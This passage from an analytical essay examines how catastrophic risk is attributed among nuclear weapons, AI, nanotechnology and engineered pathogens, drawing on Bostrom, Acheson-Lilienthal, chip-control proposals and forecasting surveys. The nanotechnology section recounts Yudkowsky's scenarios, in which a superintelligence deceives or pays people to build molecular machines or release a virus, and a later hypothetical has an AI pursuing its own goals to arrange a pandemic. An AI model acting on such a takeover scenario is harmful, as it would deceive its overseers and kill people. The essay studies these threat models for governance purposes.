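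Experts dispute the thresholds. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, or roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* puts material in the highest category from 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists says some uranium enriched to just below the 20% line is probably usable in a weapon too. These disagreements are all about how much of the same few materials is enough, so the attribution itself is not in doubt.

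### Drawing a line through nuclear science

Because nuclear weapons required uranium, people could also consider controlling them without controlling all of nuclear science. A US government committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a board under David Lilienthal, worked out a plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The report observed that uranium was indispensable, had few commercial uses at the time, and occurred in high concentrations only in special geological conditions. It added that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get it from clay or iron.

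*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it could solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or turning it into weapons. Dangerous activities included uranium mining, enrichment, running plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives. An activity was safe if it could not physically contribute to a bomb, even if its operators wanted to build one. Safe activities needed little supervision, so doctors and scientists could use radioactive tracers freely, and private laboratories could run small research reactors.

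Power stations were harder to classify. The consultants thought companies could safely run them on "denatured" fuel, which is unsuitable for bombs until a fairly complex plant removes an added material. But plants classed as dangerous would have to produce that fuel, so they would still supply about half of all nuclear power. The consultants also warned that new methods might make denatured fuel usable in weapons, and that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed". The idea is still used for uranium, in the 20% threshold, but it worked badly for plutonium. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and the IAEA now applies its 8 kg figure to nearly all plutonium, whatever the mix of isotopes.

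*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that an international authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. It also considers leaving the plants to nations and sending inspectors, but concludes that inspection alone could not police countries competing with one another.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations for the United States. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. The dispute was not about the physics, since the UN Atomic Energy Commission had approved the finding that uranium and thorium "play a unique role" in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). *The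 Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan attribute its failure to Cold War rivalry, concerns about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. A member may therefore enrich uranium, which the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered too dangerous for any nation to do, as long as it declares the material and uses it peacefully. Hatz reports the view that this bargain became possible only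 once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb.

The treaty's line is easier for governments to accept, but it lets a country come close to a weapon before breaking the rules on what it may produce. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. Guarding the material does much less to reduce the risk from weapons those states already have. The risk that they will use them depends on their rivalries and on how they decide whether to launch, including any use of AI in those decisions.

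### If a bomb needed only glass and metal

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons need no scarce material, and that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but they would never find all of them. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss at least 80.

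He generalises this into the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. States also cannot reliably solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

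Bostrom calls the easy bomb a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause destruction. Nuclear submarines, for example, deter a first strike because an attacker cannot find them all. If they were easy to track, each superpower might attack out of fear that the other was about to. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as they would if greenhouse gases were on course to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Before the first nuclear test, their colleagues had calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere,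 and luckily they were right.

On this account, the danger comes from an invention combined with a world order. Each is a component cause in Rothman's causal-pie model. The cities would survive without the easily made bomb, and by hypothesis they would also survive with near-perfect policing, so the whole risk can be attributed to either one. Bostrom looks for remedies mainly in the world order because people cannot un-invent a technology, though he also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The most important remedy is policing for Type-1 vulnerabilities and global governance for Type-2a.

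Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that research on existential risk concentrates too much on single dramatic events and should study vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards. In a nuclear war, the explosions are the hazard, and the people living in targeted cities are exposed to it. A world with small food reserves is also vulnerable, because smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests. Larger reserves could save many lives even if no warheads were removed, so part of the death toll is attributable to small reserves.

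The most serious objection to Bostrom is that his remedy might itself cause a catastrophe. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A tyrant who captured such a global system might be impossible to remove, and constant surveillance might radicalise people who would otherwise have harmed nobody. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny but does not judge whether the system would be worth having overall. That is a fair limit for one paper, but it means the hypothesis alone cannot justify the remedy.

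Critics also reply that some inventions make others less dangerous, as better vaccines do for engineered viruses, and that faster progress might shorten the wait between a weapon and the defence against it. Bostrom accepts that vulnerabilities can close, so the disagreement is about whether the defence usually comes in time. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging example, since after eighty years no country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because "at some point" has no date. Bostrom treats it as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His point about attribution holds even if the hypothesis is wrong, since the same invention can be far more dangerous under one world order than another.

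### Where AI resembles uranium and where it resembles glass

AI also has a scarce physical input. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat these chips the way they treat enriched uranium. It compares making chips to enriching uranium, and cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its benchmark results. This is good evidence that developers with more chips tend to get better models, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs many chips, because running a finished model takes far fewer than training it.

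The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that an AI model can be copied. Anyone who has the file of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can duplicate the finished product at almost no cost, whereas every new bomb needs its own plutonium. Inspectors can track plutonium by taking stock because a country that gives away 8 kg has 8 kg less. A company whose weights have been stolen still has them, so no gap appears in its accounts. Spies did copy nuclear secrets, and Hatz cites work on how they undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium.

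The amount of computing needed for a given capability also keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of eight in two years. Experts who disagree about the IAEA's significant quantities also differ by a factor of eight, but the physics that determines how much material a bomb needs does not change over time.

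Civilian use makes controls on AI more expensive. The 1946 plan listed uranium's minor commercial significance as an advantage. Hospitals, banks, search engines and software companies use AI chips, so a rule that delays chip sales affects much of the economy. Many of the writers in Hatz's review call AI a general-purpose technology for this reason, and this is the most common argument against treating AI like a weapon.

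Nuclear tests are also easy to notice, because other countries can detect the shock waves and the radioactive debris. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what the weapon did. An AI company, by contrast, can discover a dangerous capability in a private test that leaves no trace outside its own computers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, but a satellite image does not show whether the computers inside are being used to recommend films or to design a virus.

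### The dispute over nuclear-style control

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" date from mid-2023, when supporters included the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper lists three common objections: governments do not agree on the danger, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed. It answers the third by noting that most assessments credit the agency with success in monitoring countries and building consensus on safeguards. An agency for AI could inspect companies and computing clusters, as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, or certify that each country regulates its own companies properly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections.

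Hendrycks and colleagues propose that every sale of advanced chips require a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras and from chips that report their location. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and train their models to resist misuse. These added measures are sensible because tracking chips would not stop a thief from running a stolen model on hardware they already own.

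Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that stopping its spread would need unprecedented international coordination, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They add that relying on a few licensed developers would leave society poorly prepared if one of them failed. They prefer to strengthen defences where attacks arrive. For example, an email filter can check a message's sender and links, while a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud.

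Their argument is persuasive for fraud, because a society can learn from thousands of small failures. It is less persuasive for a pandemic, where the first failure might kill millions. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the assumption that defence will generally win, and they consider the open release of the most advanced models' weights a danger to national security. The two sides still agree on more than their titles suggest, because screening DNA orders is a defence that works whether a model or a virologist designed the virus.

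Supporters of chip controls can also answer the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology. A regulator could leave most AI alone and watch only the largest concentrations of advanced chips, much as the 1946 plan left tracers and small reactors free. Hatz describes the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if countries concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods early. She also reports that advocates of chip controls admit that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to the release of model weights. Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where it fails, because it helps people see which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

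Chip controls probably work best as a way to gain time. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability first takes 100,000 chips, and that the number needed halves every eight months. A rule that tracks every cluster of 1,000 chips or more would cover such training for almost four and a half years. During that period chips are a bottleneck, and someone who attributes the risk to them has identified something a government can act on. After that, a cluster too small to be tracked would be enough. If the first developer releases the model's weights or someone steals them, the bottleneck disappears much sooner for anyone who can run the model.

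The political obstacles resemble those of 1946. Hatz cites a warning that rivals will not accept an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, discusses the NPT's exchange of access for inspections as a possible model, along with proposals to build large computing facilities for poorer countries. It also points out that export controls are run by states, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and not by the IAEA, so an agency for AI would depend on the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Those countries would have to offer other governments something in return for inspections. If they kept the best chips for themselves and offered nothing else, the others would have much the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

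## Molecular nanotechnology: a danger that may depend on AI

Nobody has built nanotechnology that could destroy the world, and some of the people who still worry about it expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to invent it. This makes it hard to say whether the risk comes from AI or from nanotechnology. A bomb maker needs uranium or plutonium, but an AI that could invent molecular weapons might also be able to kill everyone in some other way.

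### Assemblers and grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines smaller than a cell that would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of an arm, press it against a chosen spot until it bonded, and fetch the next one. Chemists, by contrast, usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Living cells already contain machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, and Drexler took this as evidence that assemblers could work. He expected engineers to start with proteins and use them to build machines from stronger materials.

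Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes machinery made of stiff, diamond-like solids. He calculated that it could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (one ten-billionth of a metre) and assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, but he had no working machine to test these figures on.

An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. In the 1986 book, Drexler supposed that each one takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours the population would have doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion, and in less than two days it would outweigh the Earth if it did not run out of raw material. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to live on whatever they found outdoors could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

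Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers the term "global ecophagy", meaning eating the environment. In 2000 he had estimated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would give off more heat, so people could detect them sooner. His estimate makes a surprise attack on the whole biosphere less plausible, but defenders would still need a way to stop the replicators.

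*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought grey goo to a much wider public. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He recommended giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

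Joy thus attributed the danger to self-replication, a property that several technologies share. Self-replication matters because it allows a small release to do enormous damage, but the conditions for it differ greatly between technologies. A virus needs only hosts, while a robot that copied itself would need metals, chips, electricity and much of an industrial economy, all of which a government could restrict. Joy also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years, but that period has passed without one. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agree that self-replication is a serious challenge but object that technological prophecy tends to ignore the social context, which makes threats look larger and solutions smaller than they are.

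### Factories that cannot escape

Drexler himself came to think the fear of grey goo was a distraction. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A "nanofactory" could be a fixed machine that people supply with prepared chemicals and power. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but its fabricators would not work outside it.

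Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) cites a list of five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package: moving through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and computer, breaking down random chemicals into usable ones, and building copies of itself from them. A factory needs to build things and follow instructions, but it has no use for the other abilities. Grey goo would therefore be difficult to engineer and have little commercial purpose, and it is hard to see how anyone could create it by accident.

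Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from strategic competition. He and Phoenix thought deliberately designed weapons were a more serious problem, because they would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract investment. A country with nanofactories might produce enormous numbers of drones or missiles within weeks, and its rivals might attack first out of fear.

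If Phoenix and Drexler are right, nanotechnology no longer belongs in Joy's class. The hazard would be deliberately made weapons, and nanotechnology would be an enabling capability that makes them cheap to produce. Its marginal risk would then be the difference in risk between an arms race with nanofactories and one with ordinary factories. A ban on free-living replicators, which Phoenix and Drexler also support, would leave most of that added risk in place.

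### An AI with a choice of means

Nanotechnology has a different role in the scenarios of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a chapter on AI drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a superintelligence that works out how to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds better machines. Yudkowsky imagined that the first stages might take about a week.

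Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) ends a similar story with "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a "lower bound", meaning a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which an AI first weakens humanity with an engineered virus and later develops molecular machines. They offer it as an illustration because they do not claim to know what method a real superintelligence would use.

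The but-for test gives different answers depending on what people could do without AI, and on what an AI could do without nanotechnology:

| Situation | Without AI | Without nanotechnology | Risk attributable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build molecular weapons unaided, and AI adds nothing | Risk remains | Risk disappears | Nanotechnology |
| Only a superintelligence can build them, and it has no other means | Risk disappears | Risk disappears | Both, in full |
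| Only a superintelligence can build them, but it could use a virus instead | Risk disappears | Most of the risk may remain | Mainly AI |
| People can build them unaided, and a superintelligence has other means | Some risk remains | Some risk remains | Each, in part |

Yudkowsky's argument belongs in the third row. Suppose a hostile superintelligence has three possible means of causing a catastrophe, including nanotechnology, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%, or 75% without nanotechnology. The attributable fraction is therefore about 14% for nanotechnology and 100% for AI. If nanotechnology were the only means, the total risk would be 50% and both fractions would be 100%.

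Even if the superintelligence did use molecular machines, removing nanotechnology in advance would mostly have led it to kill people by another means. It is also unclear how anyone could remove it, since a ban on human research into assemblers would do little if the AI could invent them without that research. The second row describes a world in which chemistry or biology rules out every other means, which legislation cannot bring about. Governments can, however, act on steps that several means share. In Yudkowsky's scenario the AI needs a laboratory to fill its order, and an AI that used a virus instead might need one too. Screening orders could obstruct both, although it would work less well against a protein that does not resemble anything dangerous.

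Assuming that the three means are independent may therefore overstate the AI's chance of success. If each requires months of laboratory work that people would notice, the same obstacle could stop all three.

### Would the machines work?

The physicist who writes as titotal examined the evidence for molecular machines in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023). In the early 2000s, a group around Freitas and Merkle planned to develop a nanofactory in four stages and sell the first ones by 2030. Nearly all of the group's work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With germanium at the tip, the tool failed in four out of five runs because the atoms tended to come away with it. A later paper claimed that the tool would succeed every time, which titotal finds unlikely. Two such tools would also fuse if their tips touched.

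The experiments did not get as far as testing the tool. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. It then moved to silicon, where it managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used this kind of equipment to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out their company's name in atoms. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. A commenter on another copy of the post replied that two or three private companies were still working on the problem.

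Richard Jones, a physicist and the author of *Soft Machines* (2004), doubts that Drexler chose the right kind of machine. At the scale of molecules, heat shakes everything constantly and surfaces stick together. Proteins work because they are flexible and make use of this motion, whereas rigid gears and arms would have to resist it. Jones argues that Drexler's machines would face severe problems with friction, unstable surfaces and contact with the ordinary environment, though he does not claim that they break a law of physics. He thinks nanotechnology will probably make more progress by imitating cells. *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a replicator living outdoors would likewise run short of any rare elements it was made of.

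If Jones is right, any molecular machines that work will look a lot like biology. The virus and the nanobot would then not be independent means, and part of the risk in Yudkowsky's scenarios would be attributable to biotechnology.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his argument needs only some sufficient means. One commenter on the post pointed out that highly engineered bacteria might be enough. Another warned against changing the mechanism too easily. Suppose Alice keeps saying a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. If an expert shows that the boilers are sound and she then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead, she may be right, but her listeners should become somewhat less confident that it will sink.

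A third commenter answered that the real prediction was about a skilled saboteur, and that the boilers were only an example of what he might do. Someone replied that people choose their clearest examples. If ten proposed ways of sinking the ship all proved impossible, everyone should worry less about the saboteur, so ruling out even one should lessen the worry a little.

The second commenter's argument is stronger. With the invented numbers, losing one of three independent means lowers the risk from 87.5% to 75%. Losing the only means that anyone had worked out in detail should lower it by more, because the others may also fail on inspection. Doubts about nanotechnology also reduce its share of the risk, so the remaining risk depends more heavily on AI and on the other means.

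The two sides also disagree about how much faster an AI could work. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck, since people would have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and accurate simulations can take weeks even on supercomputers. An AI could automate the laboratory, but it would first have to build that laboratory without nanotechnology. One commenter on the post thought there was roughly an even chance that a million superintelligences, with a country of obedient people to help them, could build something like a nanofactory within a few years. titotal thought it would take longer and that some of those people would warn the rest of the world. Both admitted that they had little evidence for the timing.

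### Which should come first?

If people will eventually have both technologies, the order may affect their chances of survival. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that superintelligence should preferably come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from molecular weapons, but nanofactories would do little to protect them from a hostile superintelligence. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then survive superintelligence.

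Suppose that nanotechnology would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe if it came first, and superintelligence a 20% risk whenever it came. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 28%, because the chance of surviving both is 90% × 80%, or 72%. The order of arrival therefore changes the total risk, whereas in the earlier example of AI and DNA synthesis it changed only how much of the risk appeared to come from each technology.

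The conclusion depends on the 20% risk from superintelligence staying fixed. Bostrom accepts that a later superintelligence might be safer, because researchers would have had more time to learn how to control it. In this example, developing nanotechnology first is better if the delay cuts the risk from superintelligence to below about 11%. But nanotechnology might also make computers much cheaper. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 chapter that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI without making it easier to build a safe one. If so, the years after nanotechnology might be a bad time to develop AI.

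People drew practical conclusions from such arguments. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, and urged people to build a friendly AI quickly to prevent it. In an email discussion, *Re: No nanotech before AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) also considered a slower arrival, in which the first nanomaterials might cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram and prices would fall about tenfold each year. This pace would give governments some time to react.

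The predicted catastrophe did not happen, and AI has since advanced much faster than molecular manufacturing. The case for hurrying to build superintelligence as a protection against nanotechnology depended on people being able to build assemblers without advanced AI. If they need a superintelligence to do it, hurrying brings both dangers closer, and the case is much weaker.

### When "nano" only means small

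The word "nanotechnology" also covers materials already on sale, such as the very small particles of titanium dioxide in some sunscreens. These have almost nothing in common with assemblers except scale. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering (2004), in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, treated self-replicating machines as too remote to need regulation and concentrated on these materials. They saw little new risk in most of them, particularly where the particles are fixed inside a solid product, but worried more about free particles that people might inhale. A substance can be more reactive as very small particles because more of it is at the surface, so the academies recommended that regulators treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance.

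Regulators then had to decide what counted as "nano". In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as one in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Because the threshold is based on number rather than weight, a powder with equal numbers of spheres 50 and 500 nanometres across is a nanomaterial, even though the larger spheres make up 99.9% of its weight.

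Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, once supported a regulatory definition. He later argued in *Don't define nanomaterials* (2011), published in *Nature* a few months before the Commission's recommendation, that a single definition would not capture what makes a material risky. Biological effects do not suddenly change at 100 nanometres, and they depend on features such as shape and surface chemistry as well as size. He wanted regulators to list the relevant attributes and act when a material reached a trigger value for any of them. Hermann Stamm, of the Commission's research centre, replied in *Nature* that regulators need a definition to identify the materials they should examine.

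The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats the definition as a measure of danger, and there are good toxicological reasons not to. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify the others. Quartz dust causes the lung disease silicosis even when its particles are many times too large to count as nano. Size matters partly because it affects how deep a particle travels into the lungs, but much of the harm depends on other properties. Similarly, people can tell little about whether a plant is poisonous from knowing that it was gene-edited.

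In 2022 the Commission restricted the definition to solid particles and removed an option to set the threshold below half in special cases. It kept the range of 1 to 100 nanometres and the count by number. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, take a powder out of the definition by mixing in enough particles of 110 nanometres, without removing any of the smaller ones.

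## Estimates that divide catastrophic risk among technologies

Several published tables give AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens each a probability of causing a global catastrophe. The rows can overlap, because AI would usually need a hazard such as a nuclear weapon or a virus to kill large numbers of people. A pandemic that people caused with the help of AI, for example, could belong in two rows. Small differences in the wording of the question can determine which row it goes in, and for some tables the person giving the estimate chooses. Readers still tend to use these tables to rank the technologies, as though each row covered different events.

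### Who gave the numbers

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. In their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% from all wars together, 2% from the biggest engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear wars. These categories overlap. Nuclear wars are included in all wars, and a superintelligence that killed everyone with molecular machines, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would fit both the AI and nanotechnology categories. The survey had no rule for choosing between them.

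In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of "existential catastrophe" over the next hundred years. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He puts the risk at 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He warns that any of these estimates could be three times too high or too low.

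The forecasting website Metaculus has run its "Ragnarök" series since 2018. Forecasters estimate the probability that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100, and the probability that such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to an AI "failure-mode", nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or some other cause. Multiplying the first probability by each of the others gives a figure for each technology. In September 2023 the results were 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war, 1.52% for biotechnology and 0.02% for nanotechnology. The AI figure had doubled since June 2022.

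The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gave people more time and better incentives. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to the organisers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

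Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report a median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For a nuclear catastrophe, the institute reports 8% among nuclear experts and 4% among superforecasters.

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
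| Oxford survey, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% (including natural pathogens) | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |

Dividing the AI column by the total gives AI a share of 26% in the Oxford survey, 60% in Ord's table, 50% among the experts and 38% among the superforecasters. The ranking also depends on how severe a catastrophe has to be to count. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

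All these figures are now old. The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the AI numbers depended heavily on how soon advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, but in the survey they put it at 1% on the assumption that AI able to substitute fully for human labour exists by 2070. For a reader who now expects such AI much sooner, the 0.38% in the table is not a reliable guide to what these forecasters would say today.

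### One pandemic under four rules

In one hypothetical case, a small group in 2040 uses an AI model to design a virus, orders the DNA, and releases the virus, killing a billion people. In a second, an AI system pursuing its own goals pays a laboratory to make the same virus and arranges its release. For Ord's table, both cases also assume that civilisation never recovers.

| Rule | A group uses AI to make the virus | An AI has it made for its own purposes |
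|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey: people killed in an engineered pandemic, or by superintelligent AI | Pandemic | Both, if the AI is superintelligent |
| Ord: engineered pandemics, or unaligned AI | Pandemic | Probably AI |
| Metaculus: an engineered pathogen, or an AI failure-mode | Pathogen | Arguably both |
| Tournament: an engineered pathogen, or AI as a direct or proximate cause | Both, if the group would almost certainly have failed without AI | Both |

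The AI row excludes most misuse because Ord's estimate covers "unaligned" AI and Metaculus's covers an AI "failure-mode". A model that helps a terrorist may be working exactly as its user wants, so it may not fit either description. Ord's 10% therefore doesn't cover everything AI might contribute to existential catastrophe.

The tournament's rule is the widest. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same institute, describes it in a footnote. Extinction counted as due to AI if AI was "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths". This included events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the preceding year.

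This is the but-for test with a time limit. It needs a limit because AI may eventually play a part in so much of the economy that hardly any event would have happened without it. But one year is short for a biological attack. If the group used AI to design the virus and then kept it in a freezer for 18 months, AI's part in the design would fall outside the window, although the pandemic would depend on it just as much. The rule as described also doesn't specify whether to count the year back from the release or from the deaths, which matters because a pandemic might take three years to kill a tenth of humanity.

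A related Metaculus question instead tests whether a catastrophe is "principally due to" the deployment of AI systems. This wording prevents double counting because a catastrophe can have at most one principal cause. But the forecaster then has to decide whether the AI or the DNA mattered more, and when both were necessary, there may be no fact that settles it.

The teams' written arguments suggest that many participants did count other technologies' hazards under AI. Hadshar's summary lists engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and starts a nuclear war. The same team also brought up Drexler's grey goo and asked what would stop an AI from building it, treating nanotechnology, which had its own rows in 2008, as something an AI might use.

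The nuclear question covered incidents involving nuclear weapons, including their use by terrorists, so a nuclear war started by AI belongs in that row too. The pathogen question was also defined by the hazard. The organisers asked it in separate surveys, without team discussion, because they feared participants might work out dangerous ideas together.

A pandemic can also fit none of the categories. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, notes that experts gave engineered pathogens a much higher overall risk than superforecasters did. Yet the two groups gave similar answers about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons by states or others. This may be because the experts had in mind a route that the questions did not cover, such as a deliberate release by an AI. The tournament defined a "non-state actor" as an individual, group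 or organisation without official ties to a government, which may exclude an AI acting alone. The second version of the pandemic could therefore count twice in the main forecasts but not at all in the questions about routes.

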